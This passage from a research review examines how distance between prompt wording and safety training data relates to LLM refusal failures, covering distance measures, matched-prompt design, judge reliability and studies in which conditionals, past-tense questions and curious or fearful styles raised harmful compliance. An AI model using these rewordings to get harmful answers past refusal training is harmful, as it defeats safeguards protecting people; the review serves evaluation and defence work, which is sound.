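PPL = exp[−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *y*₁ … *yᵢ*₋₁)]

where *yᵢ* is the *i*th of *n* tokens. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. To use it as a distance, a researcher trains a model on the reference texts and calculates the perplexity of a new prompt. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, did this with prompts from real chatbot users.

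One rare word can distort the perplexity of a short prompt. Suppose that every word in a text has a probability of 1/2 except one, which has a probability of 1/1,000. The perplexity is 6.9 if the text has five words, 2.7 if it has 20, and 2.03 if it has 400. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) describes a well-formed sentence that had the highest perplexity of several examples partly because it used "carrot" to describe a sound. A text full of repetitions and one with very simple vocabulary and structure had the lowest perplexity. Low perplexity can therefore result from a text's simplicity rather than its closeness to the training data.

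Seegmiller and Preum found that their perplexity score was slightly lower for prompts from different groups of users than for random samples of prompts, although all their other measures detected a shift. They suspect that the models' vast pretraining data had made most prompts unsurprising. Perplexity scores from different models also aren't directly comparable, because they depend heavily on what each model was trained on (*Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity*, 2025).

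Subtracting one model's score from another's is a partial remedy. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues describe translation researchers who trained two models, each on a different kind of text, and scored a sentence by the difference between its average log probabilities under the two models. A rare word lowers both averages, so much of its effect cancels. They add that using these scores to select training data worked better for older statistical translation systems than for neural ones.

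### Embedding distance

An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network produces for a text, and texts with related content usually have similar lists. The usual measure of difference between two embeddings *p* and *q* is cosine distance:

*d*(*p*, *q*) = 1 − (*p* · *q*) / (‖*p*‖ ‖*q*‖)

The cosine distance between two embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent texts, is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. A single prompt can be scored by its distance from the average safety example or from the nearest one, which is the better choice if the safety data form several clusters. To compare whole sets of texts, Seegmiller and Preum used MAUVE, which sorts embeddings into groups and compares how often texts from each set fall into each group. The score runs from 0 for very different sets to 1 for similar ones. They took the embeddings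 from the model under study so that the distance would reflect how that model represents the prompts.

Embeddings are convenient but hard to interpret. Nieth and colleagues chose grammatical features over the embedding-based measure MAUVE because nobody can tell what makes two embeddings differ. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues add that simple geometric distances work poorly when embeddings are very long lists of numbers, because all the distances start to look alike. Close embeddings also don't guarantee similar behaviour. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) reports only weak correlations between how close two prompts' embeddings were and how similarly models performed on them in tests of science, mathematics and instruction following.

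### Separating register from topic

| Measure | Compares two sets? | Scores one prompt? | Does topic affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Yes | Only a long one | Depends on what is counted |
| Proxy A-distance | Yes | Yes, by the classifier's probability | Depends on the classifier's input |
| MMD | Yes | No | Depends on the features |
| Mahalanobis distance | By averaging over prompts | Yes | Depends on the features |
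| Perplexity | By averaging over prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Embedding distance | Yes, with MAUVE for example | Yes | Yes, often strongly |

A chat message about tomatoes and a chat message about a parked car share a register, but they would be far apart on any measure that depends on vocabulary. Perplexity and ordinary embeddings always mix register with topic because they use the whole text. With the other four measures, the researcher can choose the input. For example, Jensen-Shannon divergence mostly measures register when applied to grammatical features and topic when applied to nouns.

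Much of the older evidence mainly measures differences in topic. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, follow Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues in calculating Jensen-Shannon divergence from the 10,000 most frequent words after removing stop words. Stop words usually include "I", "you", "not" and "if", which are among the words that Biber's dimensions depend on, so the words that remain mostly reflect subject matter. Both studies call what they measure "domain", a term that Calderon and colleagues say can cover topic, style, genre, syntax, register and medium.

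Counting only grammatical features removes most, but not all, of the influence of topic. Histories use the past tense, recipes use commands, and "irrigation" counts as a nominalisation even when the writer uses it only because the topic is farming.

Matched prompts are a stronger control. If wordings *a* and *b* express the same requests, the difference *d*(*b*, *S*) − *d*(*a*, *S*) can't come from subject matter. This holds even for perplexity and embeddings, although the difference will still reflect changes in vocabulary, such as "irrigation" for "water".

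A third option is to calculate both a grammatical distance and an embedding distance for each set of prompts, then test whether grammatical distance still predicts harmful compliance among sets with similar embedding distances. This works only if the two distances don't always rise together, because otherwise no statistical method can separate their effects.

Before trusting a measure, a researcher could test it on cases with a known answer. Chat about gardening and chat about cars should be only slightly further apart than two random samples of chat. Chat about gardening and legal notices about gardening should be much further apart. If a measure places the gardening chat closer to the legal notices than to the chat about cars, it is measuring topic rather than register.

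### Choosing the reference corpus

The ideal reference corpus is the set of requests in the model's safety training data, without the answers, because the aim is to compare requests with requests and refusals have a register of their own. Pretraining data would be a poor substitute because they include almost every register, so few prompts would be far from all of them, and because the model didn't learn to refuse from them.

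Companies rarely publish their safety data. The main exceptions are open projects such as Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus, from a group of Swiss institutions. With these, a researcher can measure distance from a model's actual training data and calculate relative distance, which compares the safety data with the instruction data. The researcher first has to pick out the safety examples, and there may be few of them, as in the Tulu mix that Klerings and colleagues studied.

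A closed model's training data is unpublished, so researchers have to measure distance from a proxy. One candidate is an open safety dataset, on the assumption that developers write or collect similar examples. Measuring the same wordings against several open datasets would show how much the results depend on which dataset is used. If the wordings rank in the same order of distance from every dataset, that order may well hold for the unpublished data too. If the rankings disagree, any distance calculated for a closed model is close to a guess.

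Collections of real user prompts could also stand in for training data. WildChat, which Seegmiller and Preum used, contains about a million conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. It could approximate instruction data, but it is a poor proxy for safety data, particularly in the version they used, which leaves out toxic conversations.

Such collections also go out of date. The average MAUVE score between WildChat training prompts and prompts from later months was 0.54, compared with 0.96 between random samples of the whole collection. Seegmiller and Preum read a few representative pairs and found that earlier prompts tended to be casual and exploratory, while later ones were longer and more elaborate, with explicit formatting instructions. This change happened within 14 months and is partly a change of register.

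A reference corpus may also contain several kinds of text. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues found that, on most measures, texts were slightly closer to those in the nearest other dataset than to others in their own. They advise grouping texts by similarity instead of treating each dataset as one kind of text. For safety data, this would mean measuring the distance from a prompt to the nearest group of examples.

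### How well distance has predicted other errors

Researchers were using these measures to predict the mistakes of language software long before anyone applied them to refusal. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on one kind of text and tested it on others. They covered 130 combinations across three tasks: labelling parts of speech, finding names, and judging whether a review is positive. They then correlated 12 distance measures with the drop in performance. Four of them give a fair picture:

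| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (words) | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| MMD, range over four kernels | 0.24 to 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.50 | 0.52 to 0.62 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

No measure was best at everything. Simple word counts did about as well as more elaborate methods, and cosine distance, though popular, was nearly useless. Changing only the kernel more than doubled MMD's correlation for names.

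Calderon and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 21 models, seven tasks and over 14,000 shifts from one kind of text to another. They pointed out that there are two ways to measure a drop in score. Suppose a model scores 90 on the kind of text it was trained on and 75 on a new kind. The difference of 15 points is what they call the source drop. If a model trained on the new kind would have scored 80 on it, the target drop is 5 points. Those 5 points are due to the mismatch, and the other 10 arise because the new texts are harder.

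For models trained on one kind of text, the correlation between Jensen-Shannon divergence and the target drop was 0.73 for judging reviews, 0.38 for writing titles and 0.02 for answering questions. Correlations with the source drop were lower on every task. For larger models given only a few examples in the prompt, including GPT-4, no correlation exceeded 0.26. Correlations were low partly because performance sometimes barely dropped. The trained models lost an average of only 0.6 points on question answering, compared with 23 on judging opinions about particular aspects of a product, where the correlation with the target drop was 0.54.

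The distinction between the two drops also applies to refusal. A model may give more harmful answers to a distant wording because its safety data didn't cover that wording, or because harmful intent is harder to recognise in it regardless of training. Comparing the model's performance on near and distant wordings measures only the source drop. Measuring the target drop would require a second model with safety training in the distant wording.

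Distance has been a better predictor in translation. *Predicting Machine Translation Performance on Low-Resource Languages* (Khiu, Toossi and colleagues, 2024) used results from a model that translated English into five South Asian languages after further training on either the Bible or government and news texts. Scores were much lower when the test text did not match the training text. After training on 25,000 government sentences, the model scored 47.0 on Sinhala government text and 1.2 on the Sinhala Bible. A simple formula based only on Jensen-Shannon divergence predicted the scores with a typical error of 5.6 points, compared with 13.2 for one based only on the amount of training data. But these are extreme contrasts between a few collections that differ in topic as well as register, so the result is weak evidence about smaller shifts.

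Most of the models in these studies are now very old, and results from tests on newer ones are less consistent. Seegmiller and Preum's test is the most relevant because it uses real prompts. They trained 81 models on different parts of WildChat and tested them on prompts from later months, other groups of users or other places, in 192 combinations. A judge model compared each answer with one from another model, whose training data included the test period, group or place.

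| Type of shift | Average MAUVE (lower = further) | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later months | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Other user groups | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Other places | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Within each type of shift, larger distances tended to go with more losses. For example, prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar, and a model trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of comparisons on California prompts, compared with an average of 88% for shifts between places. But distance did not predict which type of shift would have more losses. Models lost about twice as often on prompts from other user groups as on prompts from later months, even though the prompts from other user groups were closer to the training data.

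The study's design may explain some of this. In the tests on later months, the rival's training data came from all the months up to the test, so much of it was from the same period as the other model's. In the tests on user groups, the rival's data came entirely from the group being tested, which gave it a bigger advantage. Some frequent users also sent the same template repeatedly, so their rivals may have trained on near-copies of the test prompts. In the tests on places, language may account for part of the distance, because one of the published examples from Paris is in French, although the prompts were supposed to be in English. The study measured the quality of answers and did not measure refusal.

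Other recent results offer limited support for perplexity and embeddings. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) replaced the content of logic problems with nonsense words while keeping their logical form. Perplexity rose from about 10 to about 30, but it did not reliably predict how well models solved the problems. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) reports a strong correlation between embedding distance and accuracy in large models. However, the models' training data weren't available, so it measured the distance between two parts of the same dataset instead of the distance to the training data.

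A correlation found in one model may not hold in another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested versions of OLMo 2 and OPT on several kinds of unfamiliar text over the course of training. After controlling for performance on familiar text, they found that doing well on one unfamiliar test went with doing well on another in some models and doing badly in others. A convincing test of whether distance predicts refusal failure would therefore need several models and several kinds of rewording, and would compare distances both within each kind and across kinds.

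## How is refusal measured when only the wording is meant to change?

Researchers measure how wording affects refusal by sending a model several versions of the same harmful requests and comparing how often it complies. The comparison, and any test of distance based on it, is unreliable if the versions differ in more than wording, or if the judge that labels the answers makes more mistakes on some versions than on others.

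### Building matched prompts

Matched prompts are versions of one request that keep its meaning. Every version should ask for the same information, be equally harmful to answer, and read like something a person would write. Researchers usually start from an existing set of harmful requests, have a language model rewrite them, and check the results by hand.

Klerings and colleagues started with 100 harmful requests and 100 similar harmless ones, all phrased as commands. A Llama model wrote seven grammatical variants of each. It sometimes refused to rewrite a harmful request, and after five failures the researchers rewrote test requests themselves. Dropping those requests would have removed some of the ones that models refuse most readily. An earlier study had changed the tense of requests while also turning commands into questions, so its results couldn't show which change mattered. To separate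 the two, Klerings and colleagues added present-tense questions, which differ from the commands only in being questions.

For their Bengali benchmark, Islam and colleagues used 309 prompts written by a native speaker and 570 that Claude Opus 4.7 generated and native speakers reviewed line by line. Two native speakers independently labelled 143 of the generated prompts. They agreed on register for 93.7% of these prompts, on whether the prompt was harmful for 95.1%, and on whether it was authentic for only 51.7%. Most of the disagreements about authenticity concerned prompts that mix English words into Bengali. Islam and colleagues reply that such mixing is normal in Bangladesh and that the two annotators were applying different standards. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how natural many of the prompts are. Models also gave at least partly harmful answers more often to the generated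 prompts (56.9%) than to the handwritten ones (47.6%), although the two sets cover different cases.

Some requests labeled harmful in test sets aren't harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined ten prompts about political activities from a published test set. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two. Borderline requests are a particular problem in matched sets, because a rewrite that softens one slightly can make it harmless, and answering it is then not a failure. To catch this, annotators can rate the harm of each version without seeing the others.

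### When a rewrite changes more than the wording

A harmless request shows how easily a rewrite can add something:

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| "Can you tell me how often I should water my tomatoes?" | Starting point |
| "Please advise on the correct frequency of irrigation for tomatoes." | Register |
| "Write a news report on how often gardeners should water tomatoes." | Register and task |
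| "My tomatoes are dying and I'm desperate. How often should I water them?" | Style and purpose |
| "As a government crop inspector, I require the correct watering frequency for tomatoes." | Register and claimed authority |

The Bengali prompts differ in more than register. The formal version is written as newspaper reporting, the casual one is a plea for help from a friend or in an emergency, and the institutional one comes from someone who claims to work for a named organisation. Islam and colleagues present the comparison between formal and casual prompts as isolating register. But they also suggest that models answer the formal prompts because the models treat them as journalism assignments, which would be an effect of the task rather than the register.

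The distinction between register and purpose matters for the distance hypothesis, because an effect of purpose would point to competing objectives rather than distance. A linguist might object that purpose is part of register, so news prose without a journalistic purpose would be artificial. A study could still separate the two by testing every combination, including a casual request for an article and a formal plea for help. If refusal fails more often for the formal versions whatever the purpose, register has an effect of its own.

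Rewording a request can also change how harmful it is. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) tested 25 variants of each request, some of which gave the model a role or changed how much detail the user wanted. A general overview is usually less dangerous than complete instructions, so a model that provides the overview and refuses the instructions may be making a reasonable distinction.

### What counts as a failure

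Many answers fall between refusal and full compliance. Islam and colleagues use four labels:

- *refuse*: the model declines and gives nothing usable
- *policy*: it discusses only laws or institutions
- *partial*: it names methods or sources but leaves out the specifics
- *harmful*: it gives usable specifics, such as doses or scripts

An answer that opens with a disclaimer and then provides harmful content is labeled according to that content. The strict rate counts only *harmful* answers, and the loose rate adds *partial* ones. The choice of rate can reverse a comparison. For example, formal Bengali had a higher loose rate than direct English (63.3% against 50.4%) but a lower strict rate (13.5% against 18.7%).

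Other researchers use different criteria. Heverin defines partial compliance as a refusal that still includes meaningful information. Klerings and colleagues count an answer only if WildGuard, an open safety classifier, labels it both compliant and harmful. The annotators in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judge models, rated answers from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 and above as harmful even if the information was wrong. That scale measures willingness to help, which suits a study of refusal, but a study of real-world danger would exclude answers that couldn't work. Rates based on different definitions aren't comparable, even if every paper calls them attack success rates.

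### One attempt or ten

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Islam and colleagues turned this randomness off and collected one answer per prompt. Klerings and colleagues left it on, collected ten answers per prompt, and counted a request as a failure if any of the ten was harmful.

If *p* is the chance of a harmful answer on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one in *K* attempts is

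1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 0.1 and *K* = 10, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The same model would score 10% on one measure and 65% on the other.

Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how *p* varies between requests. Suppose a model always answers 10 requests out of 100 and never answers the other 90. Its rate is 10% for both one attempt and ten. Chouldechova and colleagues found that Llama 2's one-attempt rate stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the answers became more random. A rewording could likewise raise the ten-attempt rate by making the model less consistent without making it more compliant on average. Reporting both rates would show when this happens.

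In Heverin's results, GPT-4.1 complied at least partly in 5.3% of runs, and these failures were concentrated in a minority of requests. If every variant of every request had independently had a 5.3% chance of failing, about 74% of the requests would have failed at least once in 25 variants, but only 31.8% did.

### How reliable the judges are

Studies like these produce thousands of answers, so researchers usually have a judge model label them and check a sample by hand. They often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

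κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Klerings and colleagues labelled 120 answers themselves and agreed with WildGuard on 91.7% of them. With a chance agreement of 50%, kappa is (0.917 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.834, which is high. But in nine of the ten disagreements, WildGuard labelled the answer a refusal and the human labelled it compliance, so the study's compliance rates are probably too low. The sample also contained only about 15 answers for each of the eight grammatical forms, too few to show whether WildGuard makes more errors on some forms than on others.

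Agreement was lower for Bengali. Islam and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 as their judge, with detailed grading rules. On 300 answers, its kappa was 0.666 with one native speaker and 0.557 with another. The two speakers' kappa with each other was only 0.586, or 0.286 when they used all four labels. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from the task itself.

Islam and colleagues then compared this judge with two safety classifiers on the whole set of answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had a kappa of 0.667 with the judge, and Meta's Llama Guard 4 had 0.014, almost exactly chance agreement. They attribute the low figure to a difference in threshold, because Llama Guard flagged 15.4% of answers, close to the judge's strict rate. But a stricter threshold can't fully explain it. If that were the only difference, all the answers Llama Guard flagged would be among the 53.6% that the judge considered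 at least partly harmful, and kappa would be about 0.27. The near-zero kappa means that Llama Guard was largely flagging different answers.

The choice of judge also affects which wording looks dangerous. Of the five conditions, English prompts claiming institutional authority had the highest strict rate with Claude as the judge (20.8%) and the lowest rate with Llama Guard (3.3%). Telling a judge to apply a different standard may not help much. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that safety judges mostly draw the same line between safe and unsafe even when instructed to use another.

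Using several judges is only a partial safeguard. Gemini 3.1 Pro relabelled all the Bengali answers and ranked the 18 models almost exactly as Claude had, with an overall loose rate of 50.0% compared with Claude's 53.6%. This makes it unlikely that the results depend on one judge's quirks. But *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which compared four safety classifiers with 6,642 human labels, found that the classifiers were sometimes wrong even when they almost all agreed.

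That audit also found the classifiers only slightly better than chance overall. This result probably overstates the problem for ordinary studies, because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are the easiest answers to classify.

### Judges are sensitive to style too

A prompt written like a news report tends to get an answer in the same style. If judges find harm harder to recognise in news prose, they will undercount refusal failures in the condition under study.

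Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested this with 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers. A language model rewrote each answer as bullet points, as news and as a story. Human annotators labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels and agreed with them at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had barely changed what was harmful. The table gives the share of harmful answers that each judge missed:

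| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The HarmBench classifier missed twice as many harmful answers in news style as in the original style, and three times as many in stories. WildGuard handled news well, but it missed six of the 50 harmful answers when they were rewritten as stories, up from one in the original style. These numbers are small, and newer judges may do better. Still, a judge's accuracy in one style is a poor guide to its accuracy in another.

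### Correcting for judge error

A judge's sensitivity (*Se*) is the share of harmful answers that it labels harmful, and its specificity (*Sp*) is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmless. If *H* is the true harmful compliance rate, the observed rate *O* will on average be

*O* = *H* × *Se* + (1 − *H*) × (1 − *Sp*)

The first term is the harmful answers that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving this for the true rate, a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

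*H* = (*O* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Suppose a judge labels the answers to 30% of casual prompts and 25% of formal ones as harmful. Its specificity is 0.9 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.8 for answers to casual prompts and 0.6 for answers to formal ones.

- casual: (0.30 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.70 = 28.6%
- formal: (0.25 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.50 = 30%

The casual prompts looked more dangerous by 5 points, but the formal ones have the slightly higher true rate.

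Estimating the judge's accuracy once and applying it to both wordings can distort the comparison, though it saves labour. With an average sensitivity of 0.7, the corrected rates would be 33.3% for casual prompts and 25% for formal ones, so the correction would widen the gap in the wrong direction. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions and found that a shared correction made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence.

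A judge can also bias the comparison when its overall accuracy is the same for both wordings. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that each produce harmful answers 50% of the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the observed rates are 46% and 60%, because it misses more harmful answers from the first system and wrongly flags more harmless ones from the second. The same can happen with two wordings, so researchers need to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each.

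Those estimates come from human labels and are themselves uncertain. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

[*O*(1 − *O*)/*n* + (1 − *H*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *H*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

where *n* is the number of answers that the judge labelled, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that people labelled to check it. In the example, 300 answers per wording and 50 human labels of each kind would give 95% intervals of about ±12 points for casual prompts and ±17 for formal ones. The corrected figures would therefore not show which wording was worse. The lower sensitivity for formal prompts makes their interval wider, because it shrinks the denominator.

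False alarms matter even more when a request counts as a failure if any of its ten answers is judged harmful. A judge with a specificity of 0.98 wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers. If its errors are independent, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 18% of requests. At a specificity of 0.9, the figure would be 65%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

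### Harmless requests and comprehension tests

A model may refuse fewer harmful requests in a new wording because it refuses fewer requests of every kind. Suppose it refuses 90% of harmful requests and 25% of harmless ones in one register, but 70% and 5% in another. It is more permissive toward both kinds in the second register. If it still refused 25% of harmless requests there, it would be worse at telling the two kinds apart. Researchers therefore need to test harmless requests as well as harmful ones in every register.

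Harmless requests are most informative when they have similar vocabulary to harmful ones, because models seldom refuse ordinary requests. When Klerings and colleagues phrased requests as commands, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 35% of the harmless look-alikes and none of the 60 everyday requests. The two grammatical forms in which Gemma 2 2B refused the most harmful requests were also the two in which it refused the most harmless look-alikes. The Bengali benchmark has no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the formal prompts made models more permissive in general. It also can't show whether a fix would lead models to refuse genuine journalists, a limitation that Islam and colleagues acknowledge.

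The judge also needs suitable rules for harmless requests. A reply can be useless without refusing outright, for example if it gives warnings instead of the answer. *Refuse without Refusal* calls this pseudo-compliance and uses special grading instructions to distinguish it from real help. The resulting grades agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.81.

Comprehension needs its own test, because a model that doesn't understand a request can't give a harmful answer to it. In the Bengali study, TigerLLM-1B gave at least partly harmful answers to only 4.6% of formal and 4.7% of casual prompts. Islam and colleagues don't interpret that result, because the model was near the limit of its abilities. None of their four labels covers replies that misunderstand the request. Harmless questions with checkable answers, written in the same registers and at a similar level of difficulty, would show which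 models and wordings to exclude. A separate label for incoherent or irrelevant replies would catch the remaining cases.

### Length

Researchers can separate the effect of register from that of length by keeping all versions of a request similar in word count, or by adding a longer version in the original register. If the longer version has the same effect on refusal as the new register, length is a likely explanation.

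Answer length matters too. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which the observed success rate fell as models wrote longer answers, possibly because the judge's error rate changed with length. Klerings and colleagues cut every answer off at 300 tokens. Using the same limit for every answer can make the comparison unfair, because an answer written as a news article may use most of its tokens on the headline and background before reaching anything harmful.

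### Treating versions of one request as related

Some requests are easier to refuse than others however they are worded, so a model's answers to different versions of one request aren't independent. Heverin's 1,649 runs with GPT-4.1 came from only 66 requests. Treating the runs as independent would make the intervals far too narrow, so Heverin grouped them by request in the analysis.

Testing the same requests in both wordings can make the comparison more precise. Suppose refusal fails on 40 of 100 requests in formal wording and 30 of 100 in casual wording. If the two sets of requests were unrelated, the 95% interval for the 10-point difference would be about ±13 points, which includes zero. If both sets contain the same 100 requests, and the 30 failures in casual wording also occur in formal wording, the interval shrinks to about ±6 points.

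Klerings and colleagues use a paired bootstrap, which works for more complicated measures. A program draws 100 requests at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all versions of each request together. It does this 10,000 times, recalculates the result for each draw, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To generalise to other models as well as other requests, a researcher would also have to resample the models.

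Their main result compares commands with whichever of the seven other forms made refusal fail most often, and their program picks the worst form anew in each resample. This accounts for uncertainty about which form is worst, but picking the highest of seven noisy failure rates still tends to exaggerate the increase. Most of the increases they report are too large for this bias to explain. With smaller effects, it would be safer to choose the worst form on one set of requests and measure it on another.

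## Which changes of grammar and style weaken refusal in English?

Changing only the grammar of a harmful request can weaken refusal. In the most controlled test of this, Klerings and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to 16 open models in eight grammatical forms. For every model, at least one other form drew harmful answers to more of the requests than commands did. Studies of emotional style and literary rewriting also report large effects, but they are harder to interpret, and one careful test found that rewording made little difference on average.

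### Grammatical form

The eight forms were commands, statements, conditionals, requests built around abstract nouns instead of verbs, and four kinds of question (present, past, future and passive). The 16 models came from eight families, two sizes from each, and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Conditionals had the highest failure rate in every model. Compared with commands, they raised the failure rate over ten attempts by between 15 percentage points (Tulu 3 70B) and 71 (Apertus 8B).

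Larger models weren't reliably safer. In three families (Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek), the rise was bigger in the larger model. Klerings and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more prone to memorising surface patterns, but the other five families didn't show the same difference, and two sizes per family are too few to test the explanation. One existing defence, which trains a model to recover after it has begun a harmful answer, helped only a little, reducing the rise in Gemma 2 9B from 25 points to 19.

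The study started from an earlier result about tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, turned the same 100 requests into questions about the past and tried 20 versions of each. GPT-4o's harmful compliance rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 57% with one reworded attempt, and to 88% when any success in 20 attempts counted. In the seven other models, the 20-attempt rate ranged from 27% to 98%. Questions about the future had a weaker effect in all eight models, with rates of 61% in GPT-4o and 5% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

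Andriushchenko and Flammarion offered two explanations of why past-tense requests weaken refusal more than future-tense ones. Safety training data might contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or models might treat questions about history as more innocent. The later study is evidence against part of the first explanation, at least for open models. If safety data covered hypothetical requests well, conditionals shouldn't have weakened refusal the most.

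A question about the past also makes a slightly different request, for history instead of instructions, and a good historical answer needn't be a usable guide. OpenAI's o1 models often answered the reworded requests but left out detail that would have helped an attacker. Some of the rise may therefore reflect a milder request.

Klerings and colleagues tested the change of tense separately from the change of commands into questions and found that each had an effect. The table gives their results for one small model, Gemma 2 2B, which answered each request once, with no randomness. Each row covers 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects.

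| Form | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 0 | 25 |
| Statement | 2 | 30 |
| Passive question | 10 | 8 |
| Present question | 11 | 16 |
| Future question | 12 | 16 |
| Past question | 17 | 17 |
| Abstract nouns | 21 | 13 |
| Conditional | 24 | 8 |

Rewriting commands as present-tense questions produced 11 more harmful answers from this model, and putting the questions in the past tense produced another 6. The increase from commands to conditionals was 24 points with one attempt and 60 points with ten.

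The model became more permissive in general, as the harmless requests show, but this explains only part of the pattern. The model refused harmless passive questions and harmless conditionals at the same rate, yet conditionals drew more than twice as many harmful answers as passive questions. These results come from one small model, so the exact order of the forms may not hold in others.

Gemma refused 98 of 100 harmful statements, even though a statement isn't a command. This result fits poorly with a simple version of the distance hypothesis. Klerings and colleagues suggest that commands and statements may both make harmful intent more explicit. If so, explicitness matters as well as grammatical form.

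Questions, past tense, nominalisations, "if" clauses and passives each count toward a different one of Biber's dimensions. A developer who measured only the first dimension would miss most of these changes, which is another reason to calculate distance from the individual features.

### Emotional and social style

Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, tested 16 models on 512 harmful requests from three public test sets. They presented the requests in eleven emotional and social styles, such as fearful, flattering and angry. They produced each style in two ways, by placing the unchanged request inside a fixed template of emotional wording and by having GPT-4.1 reword the request itself (contextual rewrites).

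The table averages their published harmful compliance rates over the 16 models:

| Test set | Original | Templates | Contextual rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 5% | 20% | 29% |
| JailbreakHub | 32% | 45% | 49% |
| HarmBench | 10% | 20% | 36% |

Llama 3.2 3B had the largest single rise, from 7.0% to 64.5% on HarmBench with contextual rewrites. Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 1.5% to 7.0%.

These figures probably overstate the effect of style. The last two columns appear to count a request as a failure if any of the eleven styles drew a harmful answer. No single style had a failure rate above 14% on HarmBench, so 36% can't be an average over styles. The original wording had only one attempt. Eleven independent attempts with a 5% chance each would produce at least one harmful answer 43% of the time, so a rise of this size doesn't show that any particular style weakens refusal.

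On HarmBench, curious wording drew harmful answers most often (13.8%), followed by fearful (13.2%) and compassionate wording (12.2%). Threatening, scolding and passive-aggressive wording drew them least often, each under 3%. Curious, fearful and compassionate wording also had the three highest rates on MultiJail, but on JailbreakHub the rates for all eleven styles were between 9.7% and 12.8%.

The other eight styles made harmful answers rarer, if these rates are comparable with the 10% for the original HarmBench requests. One of the eight is polite or formal wording (7.8%), the closest of the eleven styles to a change of register. The comparison is uncertain because on JailbreakHub every style scored far below the original requests' 32%, a gap so large that the rates for the styles and for the original requests may have different denominators. That would not change how the styles rank against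 each other.

Panda and Rai think that models have learned to associate curiosity, politeness or vulnerability with people they should help, while safety training concentrates on explicit harm in neutral language. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the ranking better than distance alone does. Angry wording is also unlike a neutral request, but it had much less effect than fearful wording. Hostility may look like evidence of bad intent and so make refusal more likely, even when the wording is unfamiliar.

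Contextual rewrites had more effect than templates on all three test sets, though only slightly more on JailbreakHub. Panda and Rai attribute this to the rewrites' resemblance to natural language. A simpler explanation is that a template keeps every word of the original request, including any that would normally trigger refusal, while a rewrite can soften or remove those words. A rewrite can change the grammar too. In Panda and Rai's published example, the fearful rewrite is also hypothetical, so fear may not account for the whole effect.

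They also had GPT-4.1 remove the style again before the request reached the model. On HarmBench, the average rate fell from 36% to 11%, close to the rate for the original wording, which they present as evidence that the style caused the increase. But on JailbreakHub, the rate was 6% for the neutral versions and 32% for the original wording, so GPT-4.1 probably removed more than the added style.

### Literary and scholarly rewrites

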